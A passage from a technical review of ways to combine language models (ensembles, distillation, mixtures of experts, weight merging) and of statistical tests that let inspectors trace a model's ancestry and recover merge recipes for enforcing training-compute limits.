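Three members were enough to beat the estimated limit for a single model. But the experiment measures the benefit of extra compute when text is scarce, whereas a developer with eight sites could give each site different text. Li and colleagues' ensembles of specialised branches are closer to that case, and they worked even without a seed phase.

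Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times the memory and eight times the compute per token of running one. Ensembling leaves the members' weights unchanged, so an inspector would have to recognise it from the serving software, which sends each request to several models.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of other models, its teachers, and can turn an ensemble into a single model of ordinary size. The Stanford researchers generated text with the eight-model ensemble, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model from random weights on the mixture. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement while using an eighth of the compute per token.

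A student trained on the text of one 300-million-weight teacher reached a loss of about 3.43, so two thirds of the improvement from 3.57 to 3.36 did not come from combining models. The remaining third came from having eight teachers. To get it, a developer has to train all eight teachers, generate text with them, and then do a complete training run for the student.

The teachers can also differ in architecture and tokenizer. In *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a target model to match the output probabilities of such teachers. Their method first pairs tokens from the two vocabularies, using the spelling and probabilities of the ten most likely candidates. The target is an existing model, so the result descends from it but not from the other teachers.

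Large developers now use distillation to combine expert models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate experts in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used more than ten experts as teachers. The larger version of the resulting model has 1.6 trillion weights. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with five experts. Its developers chose it over weight averaging because averaging can disrupt each expert's strengths, so that gains in one subject reduce performance in another.

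Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, compared the two approaches directly. They trained six specialists from one checkpoint of a model with 35 billion weights and combined them as follows:

1. Average the checkpoint and all six specialists to get the student's starting weights.
2. Let the student answer a question from one specialist's subject.
3. At every token of the answer, compare the student's probabilities with the specialist's, and adjust the student to bring them closer.
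4. Repeat across all the subjects, with an unchanged copy of the starting weights as an extra teacher to keep the student from drifting too far.

The measure in step 3 is the sum of p × log(p ÷ q) over the possible tokens, where p is the student's probability and q the specialist's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and 0.51 when the student assigns 0.5 to each of two tokens and the specialist assigns them 0.9 and 0.1.

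The specialists, each tested in its own subject, scored 73.7 on average, compared with 70.1 for the checkpoint. The distilled student scored 73.6, recovering 97% of the specialists' gain. Plain averaging recovered 24%, and TIES, the best of the weight-merging methods, recovered 42%. Distillation took 585 GPU-hours, or about 18 hours on 32 H100s. Even at the chips' full speed, that is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, below every limit on training runs in the MIRI draft, although the draft would require the cluster to be registered.

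This version does rely on a common checkpoint. When Liang and colleagues started the student from that checkpoint rather than the average, the first and longer stage of distillation recovered 71% of the gain, down from 91%. Averaging helps because it brings the student's most likely next tokens closer to the specialists', which makes their corrections easier to learn from. Liang and colleagues left teachers with other architectures to future work.

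A student that starts from new random weights shares no trained ancestor with its teachers, so there is no shared checkpoint for an inspector to find in its weights. An inspector would have to look for evidence in the generated text or in the teachers. In the method of Liang and colleagues, the specialists have to run throughout the distillation, so the student's site must be able to access all of them at the same time.

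### Separate experts inside one network

A mixture of experts is a transformer with several feed-forward layers side by side at each level, called experts. A small additional layer, the router, decides which experts process each token:

output = g₁·F₁(x) + g₂·F₂(x) + … + g_n·F_n(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, F₁ to F_n are the experts, and g₁ to g_n are the shares that the router assigns to them. Most of the shares are zero, and the computer skips the experts with a zero share. Developers usually train all the experts together, but they can also take them from separately trained models.

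In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models separately, as in branch-train-merge, but combined them into one network that developers could fine-tune further, which an ensemble doesn't allow. They trained three copies of Llama-2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then put the feed-forward layers of the three copies and the original side by side in a new network and averaged all the other weights, including the attention layers. Finally, they trained the whole network on all the subjects for another 80 billion tokens.

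The finished model scored 47.9 on average, compared with 40.7 for Llama-2. Ordinary training on the same data reached 44.5, and an ensemble of the same branches reached 43.4. The final joint stage took 23% of the compute and, unlike training the separate branches, requires closely connected chips and all the data in one place. The finished model uses 11.1 billion weights per token instead of 6.7 billion.

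Keeping the feed-forward layers separate solves the problem of unit order inside them, because each expert's incoming and outgoing weights stay together. But all the experts read from and write to the same residual stream. Two models with different random starting weights use that stream differently, so one model's experts would receive inputs they weren't trained to process. The averaged attention layers need a common ancestor for the same reason any weight average does. Sukhbaatar and colleagues didn't test branches without a common ancestor.

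Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the joint stage. They wanted organisations to contribute to a model without sharing their data, and built the ancestor into the method:

1. Train a public model and give every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the public feed-forward layers, freezes the original layers and the attention, and trains only the duplicate and its part of the router.
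3. Collect the trained layers from all the owners and place them next to the public ones.

Training each new expert alongside the frozen public expert teaches it to work with that expert, and so indirectly with the others. In a test with four experts, this raised the average score from 38.8 to 46.7. The full version has eight experts and 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active for any token, while the public model has 7 billion weights. The full version scored 52.4 over 31 tasks after some tuning of the router on public data, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for an ensemble of separately trained branches.

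The public model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, and the eight experts on 50 billion each. An inspector who reconstructed the history of one expert would account for 1.05 trillion of the 1.4 trillion total, or 75%. The method also leaves a clear trace, because the frozen attention layers are exactly the same in every owner's model and in the finished one, unless somebody rewrites the weights afterwards.

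### When branches have diverged too far

Freezing the shared layers works less well in the later stages of training. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tried it when adding experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-weight model that could already follow instructions. With the input and output layers frozen, the tool-use expert could not learn the new tokens that mark a function call, and it scored 20.3 on tool use, compared with 46.4 without the freeze.

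Their method, BAR, therefore unfreezes more layers at each stage. Mid-training (further pre-training on a large collection of texts about one subject) changes only the expert's own feed-forward layers and router. Fine-tuning also changes the input and output layers, and reinforcement learning changes everything except the frozen copy of the original model's feed-forward layers. Finally, the researchers put the experts side by side, average the shared layers that have diverged, and train only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

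| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 |
| Plain average of branches, with mid-training | 6.5 |
| Plain average of branches, without mid-training | 36.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 |
| BAR | 49.1 |
| One model retrained on everything, with mid-training | 50.5 |

With mid-training, plain averaging produced a nearly useless model that scored 0.3 in mathematics, although all the branches had the same ancestor. Morrison and colleagues suspect that mid-training had moved the branches too far apart. A bound in the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* is consistent with this. If d is the distance between two models and S is the greatest curvature of the loss, then:

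loss of the average − mean loss of the two models ≤ S × d² ÷ 8

Doubling the distance quadruples the damage that the bound allows, though the actual damage may be much smaller.

The Branch-Train-MiX model came from branches trained with the same recipes, and it scored 46.7. It differed from the plain average mainly in keeping the feed-forward layers separate and having a trained router, so averaging the feed-forward layers probably caused the plain average's poor score. Mixtures of experts can therefore combine branches that have drifted too far for plain averaging, which gives developers more freedom to train branches for longer.

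The drawback is a larger model, because every new expert adds its own feed-forward layers. BAR also needs most of its experts active at once. It scored 48.2 with four of the five active, but only 36.8 with three. Because the last step changes only the router, each expert's feed-forward layers are the same in the finished model as at the site that trained them, so an inspector with both copies could match them directly.

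### Blending models with different architectures

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, developed a way to move some of a large model's knowledge into a smaller one with a different number of layers and units. It works in four steps:

1. Record both models' activations on the same small set of texts, as in activation matching.
2. Measure how strongly each unit in one model correlates with each unit in the other, and use this to express the target's units as mixtures of the source's. A second calculation of the same kind matches the layers.
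3. Use these mixtures to translate the source's weights into the shape of the target's.
4. Blend the translated weights into the target's most active units, and leave its other weights alone.

The blend is a weighted average that worked best when the source's share was about 5 to 15%. Larger shares tended to make results worse. With a Llama model of 8 billion weights as the source and a Malay model of 1 billion as the target, accuracy on humanities questions in Malay rose from 42.3% to 46.2%. Further training raised it to 48.8%, so that figure does not measure the effect of blending alone.

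Most of the tests pair two Llama models. In the clearest test across model families, Cui and colleagues blended Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B into a small Llama model for finance. The average score on three sets of questions rose only from 0.32 to 0.34, and to 0.35 after further training. The method doesn't need a shared ancestor, but so far it has only slightly improved a small model, not combined two models equally. The result would look to an inspector like a modified copy of the target, because it keeps the target's architecture and most of its weights, and the source's contribution is small and translated.

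### Which methods need the ancestor

| Method | Shared ancestor needed? | What remains visible in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weight averaging | Yes, except in very small or very wide networks | Branches that descend from one checkpoint |
| Ensemble | No | Only each member's own history |
| Distillation into a new model | No | No weights inherited from the teachers |
| Distillation into an average of the specialists | Yes | Student and specialists that descend from one checkpoint |
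| Branch-Train-MiX | Yes, in the published version | The branches' feed-forward layers, altered by joint training |
| FlexOlmo | Yes | Identical attention layers in all the pieces, and unchanged experts in the finished model |
| BAR | Yes | The original model's frozen layers, and unchanged experts in the finished model |
| Transport and Merge | No | Most of the target's weights, and a small translated share of the source's |

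Models need a shared ancestor if their weights will be averaged or their layers put into one network. Two models without one are unlikely to be meant for either use, but the developer could still be running both as an ensemble or training a third model on their outputs. The lack of a shared ancestor therefore doesn't show that a developer isn't combining models. A duty to declare ancestors would also have to cover ensemble members and models whose outputs are used for training, and a limit on compute would have to count the compute used to train each of them.

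Many developers who don't need a shared ancestor will have one anyway. DeepSeek trained its experts from a single base model because repeating the pre-training for each one would have been hugely wasteful. The evidence for combining models with no shared training at all also comes from much smaller models. The models in the Stanford ensembles had at most 1.4 billion weights each, and the distilled student had 300 million.

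## Testing whether two models share an ancestor

In the example with a limit of 100 units, an inspector has to link at least five of the eight branches to establish a breach. If the developer kept no records, the inspector has to find the link in the weights. Measuring the distance between two sets of weights is not enough, because nobody knows in advance how far apart two unrelated models should be, and reordering hidden units moves related models far apart. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for each problem.

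### Shuffled copies as a yardstick

The first test measures evidence against the null hypothesis that the two models descend from independently drawn random starting weights. It treats only those weights as random, and the training data, their order and the code as parts of a fixed training procedure. Two models with independently drawn starting weights therefore count as independent even if they trained on the same text or one learned from the other's outputs. Two branches of one checkpoint count as related.

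Two models that started from the same random seed also count as related, even if they shared no training. A positive result therefore does not prove that the models share the partly trained ancestor that averaging requires.

The test produces a p-value, the probability of finding at least this much similarity if the null hypothesis were true. The obvious way to calculate it would be to train many independent models and see how similar they are by chance, at enormous cost. Zhu and colleagues use cheap substitutes:

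1. Measure how similar models A and B are, for example by the distance between their weights in each layer.
2. Make T copies of A, each with its hidden units in a new random order. The copies compute the same function as A.
3. Measure how similar each copy is to B.
4. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as A itself is, and calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar) ÷ (T + 1)

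If A and B share an ancestor, each unit in A still resembles the unit in the same position in B. Shuffling destroys this resemblance, so A matches B better than any of its shuffled copies do. If the models are independent, A's own order matches B no better than a random one, so A is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 copies, the test gave a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible, for Meta's Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5, a chat model descended from it. For Llama 2 and the original LLaMA, which Meta trained separately, the p-value was 0.98.

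The calculation makes two assumptions, both about A alone. The first is that the random starting weights don't favour any position in a layer, which is true of the usual ways of drawing them. The second is that training treats all hidden units alike, so that shuffling the units before training would produce the same trained network with its units in the shuffled order. Standard training algorithms meet this condition. A method that set each unit's learning rate by its position would not, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, requires a slightly more general proof.

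Under these assumptions the false-alarm rate is exact, so an independent pair gets a p-value of 0.01 or lower in 1% of cases. Model B can have any history, so an inspector who trusts the record of one model doesn't have to trust the owner of the other.

### A faster version

A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for a large inspection. Comparing 100 models gives 4,950 pairs, and about 50 of them would look related by chance. To reduce the expected number of false alarms to 0.01, the inspector would need p-values of about two in a million, which requires about half a million shuffled copies for each pair.

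Zhu and colleagues therefore added a version that needs no copies. It pairs the hidden units of A and B in one layer by the similarity of their incoming weights, using the same assignment algorithm as weight matching. It then checks whether each unit's best partner has the same position in the other model. If π(i) is the position of unit i's partner and h is the number of units, the rank correlation between the two orders is:

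r = 1 − 6 × Σ (π(i) − i)² ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Suppose a layer has four units, and their partners in the other model are units 1, 2, 4 and 3. The squared differences between the paired unit numbers add up to 2, so the Spearman correlation r is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, and r is close to zero in a large layer. A standard formula converts r into a p-value. Each feed-forward layer of the smallest Llama 2 has 11,008 hidden units, so even a correlation of 0.05 gives a p-value below one in ten million.

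The last step combines the p-values of all the layers using Fisher's method, which sums their logarithms. For example, two layers with p-values of 0.01 each give a combined p-value of about 0.001. Fisher's method is valid here because each layer can be shuffled separately, which makes the layers' p-values independent under the null hypothesis.

### Results on published models

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 published models with the architecture of the 7-billion-weight Llama models, whose family relationships are documented. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The faster version found all 69, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, the limit of what the software could represent. The exact value means little, since an error in the assumptions or the code is far more likely. The p-values of the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

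Most of the related models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, so most of the 69 pairs are siblings or more distant relatives rather than parent and child. An inspector with two branches would also be comparing models related in this way.

The hardest case was Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 had received. The test still found the relationship easily. In the example with eight sites, each branch adds 50% to its ancestor's training, which is not much more. But the splits that hide the most compute happen much earlier in training. If the ancestor takes 5 units and each branch 40, each branch trains for eight times as long as the ancestor did, and none of these experiments tested a comparable case.

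The test also worked on a few larger models. It linked Miqu, a leaked Mistral model with 70 billion weights, to the Llama 2 model of the same size. It found no link between that Llama 2 model and Llama 3.1.

A false alarm seems most likely when two developers train their models the same way. To check for one, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the two models after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, using four different tests each time. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests.

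### A second test for disguised models

Shuffling the hidden units of one model defeats the first test, because corresponding units are no longer in the same positions. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this with a disguised copy of Llama 2 whose outputs were identical to the original's. The faster version of the test gave a p-value of 0.52, which is no evidence that the two models were related.

The second test uses a feature of the gated feed-forward layers in most current language models. Each hidden unit in such a layer calculates two values from its input, a gate value and an up value, and multiplies them, after passing the gate value through a nonlinear function. The test works as follows:

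1. Run both models on the same text and record the two values for every hidden unit.
2. Pair the units of A and B by their gate values alone.
3. Pair them again by their up values alone.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two pairings.

The two pairings match each unit to the same partner if the models are related, but there is no reason for them to agree if the models are independent. Shuffling the units changes both pairings in the same way, because a developer who moves a unit's gate weights must move its up weights with them to keep the model's outputs the same. Whether the pairings agree therefore doesn't depend on the units' absolute positions.

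Nobody has proved that the result is a valid p-value, because nobody can list every change that preserves a model's outputs. In practice it behaved like one, with results spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 over the 141 independent pairs. For all the related pairs, the results were again too small to represent. The disguised copy of Llama 2, which combined shuffled units with rotations and changes of scale, was as easy to recognise as an undisguised one. An older fingerprint, HuRef, gave the same copy a similarity to Llama 2 of about 0.1, close to the values for independent models.

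In a tougher trial, Zhu and colleagues replaced Vicuna's feed-forward layers one at a time. Each replacement was twice as wide, started from new random weights and was trained to imitate the original layer. The p-values for the replaced layers ranged from 10⁻²⁶ to 10⁻⁶¹⁴. These layers had inherited no weights, so the test must detect more than inherited weights. That makes it harder to evade, but a positive result for a single layer could also come from imitation.

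The second test works on models of different depths and widths, and can identify the parts they share. Meta made the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 by cutting down the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and Zhu and colleagues matched each of the smaller model's 28 layers to one of the larger model's 32. An inspector could use this test on a mixture of experts, where only some layers may come from a common ancestor. For models without gated layers, such as GPT-2, Zhu and colleagues first trained a gated layer to imitate the original one. The test then gave p-values of about 10⁻⁶⁰ or less for related models and between 0.36 and 0.77 for independent ones.

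Zhu and colleagues tried to undo a rotation by calculating the one that brought two models closest together, but this failed because it brought independent models together as well. An ancestry test with too much freedom in how it aligns two models will mistake independent models for related ones.

### The centred residual signature

Instead of lining up hidden units, a test can compare something that their order doesn't affect. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the weights out of a feed-forward layer by the weights into it:

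M = W_out · W_in

If a developer reorders the hidden units with a permutation matrix P, the product M = W_out·W_in becomes W_out·Pᵀ·P·W_in, and the two permutations cancel. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves M unchanged. M is a d × d matrix, where d is the width of the residual stream, so it has the same size and meaning for every layer.

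Even unrelated models have something in common in M. In trained networks with a residual stream, the entries on the diagonal of M tend to have the same sign, so M contains a multiple of the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Networks without residual connections don't develop this pattern. Thakur and Khoury suspect that it arises because each layer learns only a correction to what the residual stream already carries, but they don't claim to have proved it. Since the pattern says nothing about ancestry, they subtract it:

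R = M − (tr(M) ÷ d) · I

Here tr(M), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The remainder R is what they call the centred residual signature. The similarity of two layers is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in their signatures, divided by the lengths of both:

similarity = Σ R_A × R_B ÷ (‖R_A‖ × ‖R_B‖)

The score for two models is the average similarity over all their layers, after an assignment algorithm has paired the layers up. It is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

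To illustrate the effect of the subtraction with an invented example, let M_A have rows (−3, 1) and (2, −1), and let M_B have rows (−1, 2) and (0, −3). Without the subtraction, their similarity is 0.55. Both matrices have a trace of −4, so the subtraction adds 2 to every diagonal entry. The resulting signatures have rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1) for A and (1, 2) and (0, −1) for B, and their similarity is exactly 0. The effect is much smaller in real models. For independent GPT-2-style language models, the subtraction lowered the average similarity from 0.027 to 0.0015, and the test separated related from unrelated models perfectly even without it.

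Thakur and Khoury tested the signature on 52 pairs of small residual networks and 45 pairs of language models with 30 million weights. In both groups, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. Among the language models, related pairs scored at least 0.855 and unrelated pairs at most 0.004. The lowest related score came from a pair in which the researchers had set 70% of one model's weights to zero. Models distilled into new random weights scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than other unrelated pairs.

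Comparing the weights directly also gave perfect separation on both benchmarks. The signature outperformed direct comparison only when the researchers shuffled hidden units. In published models with 7 to 8 billion weights from four families, shuffling removed more than 93% of the similarity that direct comparison had found between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but it didn't change the signature's score. On the small language models, the signature was also 76 times faster than matching the units before comparing the weights.

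Further training weakens the signature considerably. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against its base model, but Code Llama, which trained on about 500 billion more tokens, scored only 0.336. Seven independently trained models with nearly the same design scored no more than 0.0004. These experiments compared related models only as ancestor and descendant, so sibling scores have to be estimated. If two branches each drifted as far from their ancestor as Code Llama did, in unrelated directions, their score would be roughly 0.336², or 0.11, which is still far above the scores of unrelated models.

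Calibration is a greater weakness. The test calls two models related if their score exceeds the highest score between the reference model and a set of models known to be independent of it. With n such models, the false-alarm rate can be as high as 1 ÷ (n + 1). The seven models in the Llama comparison therefore guarantee only a rate of at most one in eight, although the large gap in the scores suggests that the true rate is much lower. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take 99 independent models of the same depth and width. An unpublished design may have none. The first test of Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by making its own comparison copies.

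Rotating the residual stream also removes the signature. Thakur and Khoury consider this a minor problem because most language models have learned scales in their normalisation layers, so a rotation alone would change the outputs. But Zhu and colleagues proved that the outputs stay the same if the neighbouring weights absorb those scales, and they disguised a copy of Llama 2 this way. In small networks, deliberately suppressing the signature lowered the score to the level of an independent model and raised the loss by only 1.5%.

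Many ways of disguising a model also leave certain quantities computed from its attention weights unchanged. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) build a fingerprint in *SELF* from the singular values of W_Q·W_Kᵀ, the product of the query and key matrices, and the eigenvalues of a related product. They report that it identifies modified versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and that REEF, an earlier test based on activations, often flagged independent models as derived.

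Singular values carry a similar risk. Ito and colleagues found almost identical singular values in ten independently trained image classifiers. On Thakur and Khoury's small language models, a simple comparison of singular values ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Any test of this type needs a trial like the one Zhu and colleagues ran, on independent models with the same training recipe.

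### Fingerprints of the random starting weights

The tests so far compare weights or activations in two trained models, and their signal comes mostly from shared training. SeedPrints, a method presented at ICLR 2026, instead looks for traces of the random starting weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains where these traces come from and tests how long they last.

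Even before training, a transformer predicts some tokens far more often than others. Li and colleagues gave random text to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights. With one random seed, a single token out of about 50,000 was the top prediction for 4 to 6% of the inputs. With another seed, it was a different token, and the share reached 10%. This happens because the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers treats positive and negative values differently, which pushes the activations for all inputs in a common direction determined by the random starting weights. Attention then averages over many tokens, which cancels their differences and strengthens the common part.

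Training covers up these preferences but doesn't erase them completely. The test compares two models in four steps:

1. Feed both models the same random inputs and record the list of numbers in the last layer.
2. For each model, find the positions in the list with the highest average values, and keep those that are high in both.
3. For each remaining position, calculate the rank correlation between the two models' values over all the inputs.
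4. Check whether these correlations are higher than those between two tables of random numbers.

Li and colleagues trained four 12-layer models from different random seeds on about 10 billion tokens each. The p-values were 0.003 or less when they compared a trained model with its own untrained version, and at least 0.035 when they compared it with another model's untrained version, even though all four models had seen the same data in the same order. The fingerprint also survived further training on children's stories and on computer code, while the four older methods in the comparison all failed on the code.

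A trained model and its untrained version have only the random starting weights in common, so the test might also link branches that split very early. But the experiments did not test separately trained branches, because every related pair was a model and its own descendant. The signal is also weak. The p-value for Code Llama and its ancestor Llama 2 was 0.002, compared with less than 10⁻³⁰⁷ in Zhu and colleagues' test. That passes the paper's threshold of 0.01 but would not stand out from the false alarms in a comparison of 100 models. The largest models that Li and colleagues tested had 7 billion weights.

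A match in this test suggests that two models started from the same random weights, but large models need to share more than that for plain averaging to work. Models from two unrelated developers might also match if both developers ran the same public code with its default seed. The test would be most useful for checking a developer's declaration, such as a claim that a model started from a particular seed.

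### What outputs alone can show

An inspector may be able to query a model without seeing its weights. Disguises that preserve the outputs then don't help an evader, but outputs also depend on many things besides ancestry. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2's next-token probabilities were closer to the original LLaMA's than to those of Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, give each model 250 fixed prompts, such as the start of a sentence about a country's capital, and list the 20 tokens that it considers most likely to come next. The similarity of two models on one prompt is:

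similarity = tokens in both lists ÷ tokens in either list

Two lists of 20 tokens that share 10 have a similarity of 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. Wu and colleagues average this similarity over the prompts. They tested 32 models with up to 32 billion weights, and a pair from the same lineage scored higher than a pair from different lineages 90% of the time. When they compared only the five most likely tokens, this fell to 87%.

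Shared training data can make models resemble each other as much as shared ancestry does. In one comparison, based on a layer near the output, Pythia models of different sizes had an average similarity of 0.48, though they shared only training data and no weights. Models fine-tuned from a known base scored only 0.39 against that base. Wu and colleagues compared outputs instead and found that Pythia models were as similar to RWKV, which has a completely different architecture but was trained on the same text collection, as they were to one another. Pythia and RWKV models cannot be averaged, so a high score on this test does not indicate whether two models can be merged.

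Telling close relatives apart is harder still. DeepSeek made several smaller models by fine-tuning published ones on text from its R1 model. For each of five, Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidates by similarity, again near the output. The true base ranked first for one model and second for the other four. For one of those four, the top candidate was another DeepSeek model that was also fine-tuned on R1's text but started from a different base.

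Generated text can also help identify individual models. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models with a billion weights each on the same data, using different random seeds. A classifier trained on up to a million samples from each model identified the source of a new text correctly 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the data order was the same and only the starting weights differed, accuracy was 40%. Testing for ancestry is a different task because it relies on what models have in common, not on the differences this classifier learns.

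Output tests are therefore best for choosing which models to examine more closely. They may also help where weight tests can't, since a student model distilled from several teachers inherits none of their weights but reproduces some of their output patterns. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distillation raised the share of cases in which student and teacher predicted the same token by 1.4 percentage points. This effect is small, and an inspector would have to distinguish it from the effect of similar training data.

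### Branches, distilled models and disguises

The tests disagree about distilled models, and they differ in the changes they survive.

| Test | Two branches of one ancestor | Student with new random starting weights | Changes it survives | Changes that defeat it | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, first test | Related, in dozens of pairs | Independent by definition | Long further training | Reordering of hidden units | 70 billion weights |
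| Zhu and colleagues, second test | Related, in dozens of pairs | Independent by definition | Reordering, rescaling, rotation, removal of layers, retraining of single layers | None found | 8 billion |
| Centred residual signature | Related by definition, but untested | Unrelated in every test | Reordering, rescaling, removal of most weights | Rotation of the residual stream, targeted suppression | 8 billion |
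| Fingerprint of starting weights | Related by definition, but untested | Unrelated by definition | Further training on different text | Unknown | 7 billion |
| Overlap of likely tokens | Usually similar | May resemble its teacher | Any change that preserves the outputs | Unknown | 32 billion |

"None found" is a modest claim, because Zhu and colleagues chose the disguises themselves. None of these papers tested a frontier model whose developer knew the test and had the money and staff to work against it. The models with 70 billion weights were undisguised, and the attempt to suppress the centred signature involved only small networks. Most of the models in these experiments were also not mixtures of experts, although most of the best models now are.

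The first test has an exact guarantee on false alarms, but none of the tests has a guarantee on misses, so an inspector can rely on a clear positive result much more than on a negative one. Measuring the rate of misses would take a contest in which one team trains and disguises branches and another tries to link them without knowing which models are related. The most useful branches to include would be those that split early and then trained for several times as long as their ancestor, because they hide the most compute and the published tests provide the least evidence about them.

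## Recovering the parents of a merged model

The ancestry tests compare two branches that may come from the same training effort. An inspector may instead get the finished model, which is harder to hide because people use it. If the developer made it by weight averaging and the inspector also has the branches, the inspector can quickly calculate which branches went into it and in what proportions.

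Suppose M = a·A + b·B, with a + b = 1. Replacing b with 1 − a gives:

M − B = a·(A − B)

Every weight in the model then gives the same value of a, as in this example with four made-up weights:

| Weight | A | B | M | A − B | M − B | (M − B) ÷ (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.28 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
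| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0.7 |

M is 70% A and 30% B. If B had not been a parent, the four ratios would almost certainly have disagreed.

Rounding or a little further training disturbs the ratios. If weight 1 of M were 0.45 and weight 3 were 0.06, the ratios would be 0.75, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. Least-squares regression finds the value of a that fits all the weights best:

a = Σ (M − B)·(A − B) ÷ Σ (A − B)² = 0.155 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.70

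The regression relies most on the weights where parents A and B differ most. With more than two parents, it has one unknown share for each.

### Reading a recipe from sampled weights

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) provides a public tool that does this calculation for models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. From each large weight matrix, the tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights, about half a million in all. The blocks' positions depend only on a fixed seed and on the matrix's role, layer and size, so they are the same in any two models with the same dimensions. The sample from a merged model is therefore the same average of its parents' samples, and the regression works without the full weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool reads 100 to 300 MB out of about 15 GB, which takes around two minutes.

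Parents that share a base model are hard to tell apart by their raw weights. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that a merge of three published models had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with each parent, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Other models fine-tuned from the same base could well score as high. Because the shares must add up to one, modelDNA can subtract the base from every model before the regression:

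M − base ≈ a₁·(A₁ − base) + a₂·(A₂ − base) + …

Subtracting the base model's weights leaves only what each model changed after the split. Changes from different fine-tuning runs are nearly unrelated, so the regression can separate each model's contribution to the merge. The remaining share is attributed to the base.

The equation also holds approximately for some other merging methods. Slerp follows an arc between two models instead of a straight line, but the difference is tiny when the models are close. DARE deletes a random part of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate, which adds noise but keeps the shares correct on average.

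Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on merges whose makers had published the recipes. NeuralPipe-7B is a slerp merge of two models in proportions that vary by layer. The shares the tool recovered correlated with the published ones at 0.999 in the attention layers and 0.970 in the feed-forward layers. The only visible error in the feed-forward layers was in the first one, where the two parents are almost identical, so no method could tell their shares apart.

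For Monarch-7B, a DARE merge of three models, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but it did not classify the model as a merge. It classifies a model as a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the mismatch left by the best single candidate. A model that is not a merge can reach about 25%, because an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little by chance. Monarch reached only 22%, partly because of DARE's noise, while NeuralPipe reached 78%. Two of Monarch's parents had also changed in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.987, which makes the split between them uncertain.

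Bin Adil and Aamir also published an inferred family tree of 55 models with 116 links. They give no accuracy figure for the whole tree, but in a separate test the tool identified the correct parent for each of the 13 models with documented origins.

Two recovered recipes are little evidence, and both came from merges of fine-tuned models with 7 billion weights. *Stemma*, a small research prototype, adds results for four more merges. Its average error in estimating each parent's share was 0.0004 for a DARE merge, 0.027 for a slerp merge and 0.126 for two TIES merges. It missed some of the TIES parents but never wrongly identified a model as a parent.

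### Finding the ancestor among its relatives

The regression needs to know which model is the base, and an inspector who finds several related checkpoints may not know which came first. A similarity score can't settle this, because A is exactly as similar to B as B is to A. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solve the problem with a third relative, the witness W. They measure the angle between two directions as seen from each candidate:

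overlap at A = cosine of the angle between (B − A) and (W − A)

Suppose a parent has only two weights, both 0, and its two children have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the children are at right angles, so the overlap is 0. From the first child, the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to the other child is (−1, 1), which gives an overlap of 0.71. The parent is the candidate with the lower overlap.

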